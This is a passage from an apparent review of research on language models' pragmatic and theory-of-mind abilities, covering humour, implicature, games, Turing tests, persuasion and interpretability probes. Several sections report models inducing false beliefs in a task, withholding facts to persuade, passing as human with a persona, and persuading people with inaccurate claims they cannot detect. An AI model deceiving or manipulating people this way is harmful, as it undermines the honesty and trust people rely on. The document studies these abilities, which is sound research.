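Gemini beat the people in five of the six columns, while most of the other models did worse than people in every column. Llama's 10% on Chinese humour is lower than the 20% it would get by guessing. Each figure is based on only about 20 questions, so a single question changes a score by about five percentage points. The comparison group was also small, with ten people from one university. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

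However, Gemini may have remembered some of the punchlines, which would make its score weaker evidence of a sense of humour. The right answer to a humour question is the line that came next in the script, and scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are available online. Cao and colleagues changed the names and shortened the scenes, but kept the wording of the dialogue.

Every model did worse on the comedies than on short stories about the same three phenomena. In English, Gemini's average fell from 99% to 87% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 68% to 41%. The stories may be easier because they contain less irrelevant material, but the English ones also come from a test published in 2023, which newer models may have seen in training.

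When the models misinterpreted the comedies, they chose the literal meaning more often than people did. On Chinese irony, literal interpretations made up 76% of the models' mistakes, compared with 15% of people's. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's mental state reduced the share of mistakes that were literal, but on the short stories the remaining mistakes shifted towards other wrong interpretations. A model may therefore reject the literal meaning without identifying what the speaker meant.

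Models often make the same mistake in *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on comments from four Chinese social media sites. One post advertised a religious visa as a way to emigrate and kept stressing how much money applicants needed. Somebody replied, "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across". The reply changes one word of a Buddhist phrase about saving people who have an affinity with the Buddha, and its verb suggests both salvation and crossing a border. GPT-5.5 noticed the satire but explained it as a serious moral attack on the advertisement, while Hong and colleagues think the commenter was mostly amused.

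Eight models wrote five-choice questions about such comments, and human annotators rejected or corrected the bad ones, which left 4,735 questions. On questions that other models had written, the models averaged 68.7%, while people scored 90.8% on a random sample of 300. The models' average dropped to 29.6% when they saw the comment without the post and the earlier replies, so the questions require context.

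Surprisingly, Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small model, came first with 81.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.7%. Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Most models answered around 90% or more of Qwen's questions correctly, but several answered less than half of Llama 4 Maverick's correctly. The gap between the average model and people is therefore probably more reliable than the ranking of the models.

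Some mistakes may come from caution rather than a failure to understand. When a commenter mocked a news story about a person with Down's syndrome becoming a lawyer, DeepSeek V4 Pro interpreted the remark as a tribute to her achievement. It may have missed the contempt, or its training may have made it avoid attributing contempt to anyone. GPT-4's trouble with faux pas came partly from similar caution, but nobody has run the follow-up tests that would show whether DeepSeek's mistake did too.

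### Taking it back

A hearer also has to notice when a speaker withdraws an implicature. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) describe an example in which Bo asks Aya whether she needs any help. Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. If she then adds that Cai must have dealt with it by now, Bo should check with Cai before going to the shop.

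The researchers collected 271 such cases. A model passed a case if it rated the implied belief more likely true than false after the first remark, then lowered that rating after the second. On conversations written for tests, the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched on, passed 76% of cases and people passed 90%. On recorded telephone conversations, that model passed 40% and people passed 72%.

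Models did about as well as people at inferring "not all" from "some", but they may not have relied on the speaker's words to do so. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every one of these questions right even when the researchers removed the remark and its context, leaving only a statement such as "not all places do this". Few things are true of all places, so the models could answer from general knowledge alone, which the Rational Speech Act model represents as the prior.

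The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models. A model had to give the implied belief a probability above 50%, but people only had to rate it above their own average rating. Since half the items they rated included a withdrawal, that average was probably fairly low. The telephone cases are also debatable. When someone says that they live close to a golf course, the hearer is supposed to conclude that they play golf near home, but a cautious hearer might not assume this.

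Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its view after an irrelevant remark in 96% of cases, but changed it correctly in only 32% of cases, whether the new remark strengthened the implicature or cancelled it. However, the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking it the same question ten times. If all ten answers were already "true", no further remark could raise the total, so the figure for strengthening is probably too low. This limit explains less of the failure to respond to cancellations, because a high total could still fall.

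### What an utterance takes for granted

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, as someone who mentions "the king of France" takes for granted that France has a king. Presuppositions are harder to interpret inside an "if" sentence. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" suggests only that Jack has a wetsuit if he dives. But liking coffee has nothing to do with owning a wetsuit, so on one theory, someone who hears "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" should conclude that Sara has a wetsuit whether or not she likes coffee.

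Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely the person in each of 90 such sentences was to have the thing mentioned. GPT-5 gave both Jack and Sara a 6. The researchers count this as a failure because GPT-5's explanation relied on the word "her" and on general facts about ownership, and did not address whether the first half of the sentence made owning a wetsuit more likely.

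But GPT-5's average rating rose from 5.8 when the two halves were related to 6.5 when they were not, which is the direction the theory predicts. The people gave lower ratings when the halves were unrelated, and seem to have relied on how common it is to own a wetsuit. GPT-5 may have understood the sentences as well as the people did, but believed the speaker when they doubted her.

Qwen2.5-7B's ratings were the most like people's, though the correlation was never above 0.38. But its written reasoning met the fewest of the researchers' criteria, 39% compared with 63% for GPT-5. The reasoning was marked by another language model, which agreed with two linguistics students about 79% of the time. A model can thus give answers like people's without giving good reasons for them, although GPT-5 may have scored higher partly because it is better at writing explanations.

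### Judging a sentence and producing one

Researchers can test a model's pragmatic skill by having it reply to someone or by having it judge another reply. For example, they can ask it how old the king of France is and see whether it answers that there is no king, or show it somebody else's answer and ask whether that answer challenges the false assumption. Most pragmatics tests are of the second kind, and people often take a good score as evidence that a model will also speak appropriately. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested this by giving 14 models both kinds of task on the same items. They call a model a listener when it judges an utterance and a speaker when it produces one.

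Their clearest results come from tests of word choice. "A sun is shining" sounds wrong because there is only one sun, and a speaker who knows that should say "the sun". In the speaker task, the models completed sentences in short German stories about fruit by choosing between "the" and "a", or between "both" and "all". In the listener task, they judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners.

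The last two columns of the table split the items into those the model judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly, and give the percentage of each group on which it chose the right word.

| Model | Judged correctly | Chose the right word | Right word when judged correctly | Right word when misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% | 42% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% | 59% | 89% |
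| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sieker and Zarrieß subtract the last column from the one before it:

Δ = P(speaks correctly | judges correctly) − P(speaks correctly | judges incorrectly)

If a model used the same knowledge for both tasks, it should tend to produce the right word on the items it judged correctly, and Δ should be large and positive. A Δ of zero means that whether the model judged an item correctly does not predict whether it can produce the right word. For GPT-4o, Δ is about −36 points, so it was more likely to choose the right word on items it had misjudged.

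Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising an error may even interfere with avoiding it. A simpler explanation, which their own breakdown of the items supports, is that many of the models tend to write "a" whatever the story says. For example, a model might face 100 items where "the" is right and 100 where "a" is right. It judges all of the first group correctly but chooses "the" in only 30 of them. It judges 80 of the second group correctly and chooses "a" in all 100. It therefore chooses the right word in 110 of the 180 items it judged correctly, or 61%, and in all 20 of the items it misjudged. Δ is −39 points, although within each group judging an item correctly made no difference to choosing the right word.

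This helps explain the negative figures, but we still can't infer how well a model speaks from how well it judges sentences. A model with a strong habit of writing "a" will keep writing it even if it can tell, when asked, that the sentence is wrong. The opposite habit could make a model look like a perfect speaker. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but misjudged 14% and 18% of the items, respectively.

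Sieker and Zarrieß had usable data on false presuppositions for only three models. On a set of false political claims, GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38% of its own answers (the speaker task) but judged 63% of answers correctly (the listener task). Mistral-7B scored 10% as a speaker and 38% as a listener, the latter hardly better than guessing among three possible verdicts. The listener task also told the models what the false assumption was, while the speaker task left them to notice it. Reminding models what Mary knew about the crisps had a similar effect, so some of the advantage in judging probably comes from being told what to look for.

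GPT-4o also provides the best evidence that skill as a listener and skill as a speaker can go together. On another set of false presuppositions, it spoke correctly on 97% of the items it judged correctly and on only 3% of those it misjudged. Results were mixed on the remaining task, which was closer to logic than to pragmatics, and several models failed to answer in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener on that task because of its formatting, so the score is almost no evidence of its ability in logic.

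Judging and producing language are also unequally hard for people. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 young children that found comprehension typically comes before production and exceeds it. If a child uses a phrase well, her parents can usually assume that she understands it. Someone who concludes from a model's convincing imitation of a novelist that the model understands people makes the same assumption. GPT-5's results on the word choices are a small counterexample, since it made errors in judgement despite perfect production.

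Still, judging whether a sentence is appropriate differs somewhat from understanding it. Many people could infer from "the sun" that there is only one, but could not explain what is wrong with "a sun". The pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Act model infers the situation and doesn't have to judge the speaker's grammar. A fairer test of whether a model can go from production to comprehension would ask it to say something indirectly, and later ask it what another speaker meant by a similar remark.

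Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, had GPT-4o invent situations in which an ordinary question would convey something beyond its literal meaning. For example, if a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the host to close it. Twelve models then chose among five interpretations of each question. On 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 did best of the models, agreeing with the human consensus 67% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 62% of the time, while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren conclude that models can write plausible indirect remarks but often fail to interpret them.

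That is the reverse of what Sieker and Zarrieß mostly found, though the evidence for it is not very strong. Arai and Ren chose the difficult items partly because models and people disagreed on them, which was bound to lower the models' scores. On their full set, GPT-4o does not look like a better writer than reader. As a reader, it agreed with the human consensus 82% of the time. When it was the writer, the consensus matched the intended meaning in only 67% of cases.

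The Chinese comments show a more striking mismatch. Kimi K2.6 answered only 32% of its own questions correctly, compared with 63% of the questions that other models had written. GPT-5.5 answered 97% of its own correctly, so the mismatch is far from universal. But Kimi K2.6's result is a good reason not to infer that a model understands a joke because it can write a usable question about how readers might misunderstand it.

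### When people disagree

All these scores depend on each question having a right answer. *CEI* (2026) had three people interpret each of 300 scenarios involving indirect speech. Their agreement beyond chance was low, between 0.06 and 0.25 out of 1, depending on the kind of remark. *CEI* argues that reasonable people differ about the emotion behind an indirect remark, and that their disagreement is useful information. If a colleague says "Interesting choice" about a new haircut, a two-line description may not settle whether she likes it.

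A longer description would help, but no description is complete. *PragReST* (2026) points out that even textbook examples depend on ordinary assumptions about context. When Grice's passer-by tells the driver there is a garage round the corner, the reader assumes it isn't three in the morning, so a model that responds with a question about the time has not necessarily misunderstood the remark.

Disagreement among readers also complicates comparisons between models and people. If three out of five readers choose one interpretation and two choose another, and answers are scored against the majority's choice, the readers average 60%, while a model that always predicts the majority gets 100%. The model has shown that it can tell how most people would take a remark, which is a useful social skill, but it may not understand the speaker any better than the two readers who disagreed.

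Leaving out the ambiguous items creates another problem. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of its five annotators agreed, and about 81% of items qualified. Annotators whose votes set the answers this way will agree with those answers at least 80% of the time on average, so the human score of 88% partly results from how the researchers chose the items.

But ambiguity can't explain all of the models' mistakes. On 343 of the Chinese questions that the annotators had revised, people's accuracy fell to 64%, which suggests that many of these questions were unclear, but the models scored even lower, between 30% and 40%. If models failed only where remarks were ambiguous, the same kinds of remarks should be hard for both models and people. In *CEI*, however, sarcasm was the easiest kind of indirect speech for people and the hardest for models, while deflection, where a speaker avoids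 the subject, was the hardest for people and the easiest for models.

A better scoring method would compare a model's answers with the whole range of human answers. If 60% of readers think the colleague dislikes the haircut, a model that is 60% confident of this has read the remark about as well as anyone could from the description, while a model that is 99% confident is overconfident. Tests of production, where the model is the speaker, need a different measure. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores a speaker in a communication game by whether a listener interprets the clue correctly. The clue only has to be understood by that listener, so the scoring doesn't require deciding what it means to people in general.

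## Games, conversations and persuasion with a live partner

With a live partner, each message or move a model makes changes the situation it faces next, whereas its answers about Mary can't affect what Mary does. Nobody asks the model whether the partner knows about the mould, so it has to work out that this matters. It also can't have memorised the partner's replies. However, a model can usually win a game or an argument in several ways, not all of which require understanding the other person.

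### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. By these definitions, correctly predicting that Mary will pay for the crisps shows only literal theory of mind.

In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure how well the model adapts by its regret, which is the reward it missed by not playing perfectly:

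Regret = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ* is the reward for the best possible play in round t, and rₜ is the reward the model got. Against an opponent that always plays rock, perfect play earns 1 per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round. The last column of the table gives the regret each player would have had if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

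| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted the opponent's next move but played barely better than random. Random play makes sense against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but not against one who has just played rock ninety times. Even when the researchers told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple learning program.

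The correct predictions are weak evidence of theory of mind, though, because after fifty rocks in a row, "rock" is the obvious next word for any text predictor. Llama-2 may have had little understanding of its opponent, rather than an understanding it failed to act on.

The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, had the opposite problem. It won nearly every round but predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves correctly. Against an opponent that reacted to its moves by playing a version of tit-for-tat, its regret rose to 0.91 per round. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind a "knowing-doing gap", but this model played better than it predicted, so a tester has to measure both prediction and play.

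### Opponents who think ahead

Sohail and colleagues compared language models with people, using computer opponents that adapt to the player, unlike one that always plays rock regardless of what the player does.

The first game was the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work only when the employer inspects. The participant always played the employee, and the employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do.

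Some models also played with a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows the average payoff per round. People averaged about 27.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people, but DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them very easy for the employer to predict.

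To find out how the players were choosing, Sohail and colleagues fitted cognitive models to their choices. These are mathematical descriptions of how a player might decide, and they make different assumptions about how much the player thinks about the employer:

- Reinforcement learning: the player repeats whatever has paid off, without representing the employer at all.
- Fictitious play: the player estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
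- Influence play: the player also expects the employer to react, and so might work for a while to make the employer relax.

The influence play model best fitted the behavior of both people and GPT-5. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were asked for a prediction, the best-fitting model changed from reinforcement learning to influence play for GPT-4.1 and to fictitious play for DeepSeek.

However, even the best of the three descriptions may be poor. When the researchers simulated DeepSeek's play under the ordinary prompt, the reinforcement learning model worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1.4%. The simulation of GPT-5 matched its payoff but changed its choice too rarely, in 43% of rounds instead of 53%. After the prompt, influence play fitted Gemini's choices best, yet Gemini predicted the employer less accurately than a coin toss would. It is hard to believe that Gemini was reasoning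 carefully about the employer, so the labels are better used to describe a player's choices than as evidence of how it made them.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of reasoning. The lowest did not reason about the player, and each of the others reasoned one step further than the one below. To win reliably, a player has to think exactly one step ahead of the opponent, because thinking too far ahead can be as bad as not thinking far enough.

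GPT-5 outscored people against opponents at every level of sophistication, and it was the only player that did better as the level rose. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each level, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek for predictions made its decline less steep but did not raise its overall score.

GPT-5 had an advantage over people because it saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while they had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how often a player seemed to identify the opponent's level and how well it scored. Still, GPT-5 adapted to a changing opponent far better than the models that Riemer and colleagues tested, and a memorised answer would not have helped it.

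### Coordinating without talking

In most conversations people want to understand each other, so a game in which the players share a goal may be more relevant. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. To succeed, the copies had to find a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the other to choose it.

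Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "saucepan", "scalpel", "knife" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "knife", which suits them both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of kitchens, and the chef should realise this.
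- If neither knows, they should choose "house", the only word that has nothing to do with either job.

Both players always know how much the other has been told, so the game tests whether they can use this information. Two players who chose at random would both pick the best word about 6% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the best word nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30% of games in which one player knew more than the other. Usually the informed player chose a word that the uninformed player had no reason to choose, much as GPT-4o didn't account for the neighbour being unable to see the snake. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini struggled.

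The results for the last case may understate the players' skill. The players don't know how the researchers chose the words, so it may not be obvious to a chef that "house" is the neutral option. No people played the game, so we don't know how often they would choose "house". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage as a player. If so, it is surprising that it struggled with any of them.

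Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally task by giving a model a goal, such as making Sally believe that the chocolate is in the basket when it is in the box. The model couldn't talk to Sally, so it had to send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, controlling who saw each move. Harder goals involved several beliefs at once, or what one character thinks another believes.

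GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although people's results varied less between settings such as a hotel and a military base. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had been achieved and asked the models questions about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering these questions than at bringing about the false beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, so the gap between answering and acting may have closed for at least some models and tasks.

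This seems to conflict with GPT-5's failure to predict what people like Mary would do in over a third of the *SimpleToM* stories. A likely explanation is that Slater and colleagues told the model which beliefs to produce, much like reminding a model what Mary knows, which also improved its answers. The characters also acted only when the model directed them, whereas real people act on their own.

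### Passing for a person

The best-known test with a live partner is the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the machine as the person 50% of the time.

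| Machine | Told only to pass as human | Also given a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |

The persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they picked the actual human when it used this persona, but it lost most of its games without it. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s, fooled judges 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Nobody thinks ELIZA understands people better than GPT-4o does, so the judges were presumably responding to something other than understanding, such as GPT-4o sounding like a chatbot.

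GPT-4.5's 37-point improvement came entirely from the prompt. Much of it probably came from style, since short, casual replies that reveal very little are believable from a shy teenager. But the persona may also have changed the content of the model's replies. Testing a prompt that specified only slang, punctuation and message length would show how much of the improvement came from style alone.

Jones and Bergen also deserve some of the credit, because to write the prompt they had to predict what judges expect of a human and of a machine. GPT-4.5 then had to stay in character under questioning. That is a real achievement, but it is closer to the fine-tuned imitations of novelists than to Turing's oral exam about the sonnet. A five-minute chat also leaves little time for difficult questions.

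### A listener immune to rhetoric

Persuasion looks like a better test of understanding, because a good persuader often needs to know what the listener believes and wants. If someone is considering a vegan diet, it helps to know whether they care about animals or dislike cooking.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game designed to make this knowledge essential. The game involves three policy proposals, each with three effects. For example, a proposal about AI might change AI's safety, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener knows only five of them and prefers proposal C.

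The persuader wins by revealing just two of the missing facts. These might be that A will speed up development, which the listener wants, and that C will reduce safety, which the listener cares about. If the persuader reveals everything, the listener will choose B. So the persuader has to find out what the listener knows and values, then withhold some facts.

In the first experiment, the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. The researchers then replaced it with people playing a role with assigned values, and finally with people acting on their own views. In half the games, the researchers showed the persuader what the listener knew and valued, and in the other half they hid it. The table shows how often the persuader won.

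| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, shown | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, OpenAI's o3 was excellent when it had access to the listener's beliefs and values, but no better than chance when it didn't. An earlier version of the experiment, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found the same pattern with o1-preview. When the listener's beliefs and values were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5), which is a poor strategy in a game that players lose by revealing too much.

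Poor theory of mind may not entirely explain o3's failure. The researchers accept that o3 may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or coped badly with a listener that volunteered so little. Most of the human persuaders' attempts failed too.

But o3 did well against human listeners while asking only 0.4 questions per game when people played a role and their mental states were hidden from o3. In those games, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The people still chose sensibly, almost never making a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been. Some volunteered what they wanted, and some may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose by it.

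The 94% for people with their own views comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded over half the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their survey answers. The contrast in the first column between 6% against the program and about half against people is more reliable. It shows that a model can often persuade people even if it lacks the ability that the program was designed to test.

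### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much more skilled persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, messaged a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

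The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

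| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as far as the uncoached debaters did. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

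In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. However, the canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing online, and most of them probably learned the job in a different setting. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

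### Knowing the listener or making more claims

In the attitude experiments, the AI's average message was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, both human and AI, those who made more claims changed people's minds more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. Listeners rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 7 points lower for making them feel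 understood. They also found it more human, which is another reason to think that brevity helped GPT-4.5 in the Turing test.

This looks like persuasion by volume, but volume doesn't quite explain how well the coached debaters did. Judging by the increase that the researchers report, the debaters made only about five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose claims that suited the listener. Each extra claim may also add less than the one before, and the evidence for a human advantage per claim was not statistically significant.

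An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested more directly whether knowing about the listener makes a model more persuasive. In it, 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some models received information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some had also trained on personal data such as age and party. This personalisation made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

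Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence did much more, adding 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible and raising the total effect from about 8.3 points to 10.6. Two of the strategies that depend most on the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing means making a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's experiences and listening without judgement.

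The small effect of personalisation, 0.43 points, measures the benefit of having background information about a listener before the conversation starts. It excludes any benefit from using the listener's replies, because every model could read those, whether or not it had background information. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. The models may have been answering each listener's objections, but they also had room to make many more claims.

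Making many claims can substitute for understanding the listener. Suppose a persuader wants Ruth to support a new bus lane. They could ask her a few questions, learn that her son has asthma, and then make one good point about air quality. Or they could make 37 points about congestion, fares, road deaths and other topics, including air quality. Ruth may be equally convinced either way, but the second approach doesn't require knowing that she has a son. o3 did something close to the second approach with its human listeners.

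In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. A model can therefore persuade someone with false claims without knowing anything about that person.

So out-persuading a world champion debater is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because a system that doesn't understand its listeners could do it with enough facts and fast enough typing. The restricted AI is more interesting because it matched the coached debaters without its usual advantages. Researchers could test how much it relied on the listener by fixing the number and length of its claims, then comparing a version that chooses them before the conversation with one that chooses them in response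 to what the listener says. If Ruth mentions her son's asthma and the second version does no better than the first, the model probably isn't making much use of what she tells it.

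## What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it uses what Ruth says about her son. If the model is available to download, they can record every number it computes while it processes her message, and can change any of them. They learn very little from billions of numbers alone, so they aim to describe the procedure the model has learned, which is the f that Hu and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on.

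### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact, such as what a character believes, from a model's internal activity. That activity consists of the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. A researcher might run a thousand stories about Sally through a model, record the activity x at the last token of each, and label each story by whether Sally's belief is true. The usual probe then computes:

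p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here p is the probability that her belief is true. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b so that p is high for the stories labelled true and low for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. If Sally wears a red hat in half the stories and a green one in the rest, a probe could probably read the colour of her hat from the model's activity, even though the colour has no bearing on the model's answer about where she will look.

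In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its answer changes as predicted. If they swap the activity that seems to encode Sally's belief, and the model's answer about the chocolate changes from "basket" to "box", that is evidence that the model uses this activity to answer. Swapping the activity for "red hat" with that for "green hat" should not affect the answer.

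Interventions can mislead too. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activity towards anger. Three raters who did not know about the push agreed that the text had become angrier, but it was mostly garbled swearing. A strong push can make a model's output incoherent, so in the best interventions, researchers predict the specific new answer the model will give and compare the result with the effects of random changes.

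### What Noor believes about the milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on two small models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After each story, each model received a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk".

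The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. A probe could not do this just by detecting the word "not" in the story, because missing the swap leads Noor to disbelieve the statement about almond milk but believe the one about oat milk.

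Zhu and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity in the direction that the probes associated with a character having a false belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about characters' beliefs and how often a model was right about both versions of a story.

| Model and push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
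| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, false-belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, false-belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction clearly affects the answers, but it helped only Mistral distinguish the two versions. DeepSeek seems mainly to have become more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, regardless of what the character had seen. Mistral started with a strong bias towards answering with the facts, and offsetting that bias may have let the information about what Noor saw determine more of its answers.

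### Looking back for the answer

Zhu and colleagues found where some models encode beliefs, but not how the models work them out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see inside the other's container. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

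1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for coffee. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and beer at the word "beer".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries copies of their marks to the end of the prompt. These match the copies stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves the mark "second drink".
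4. The model uses that mark to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

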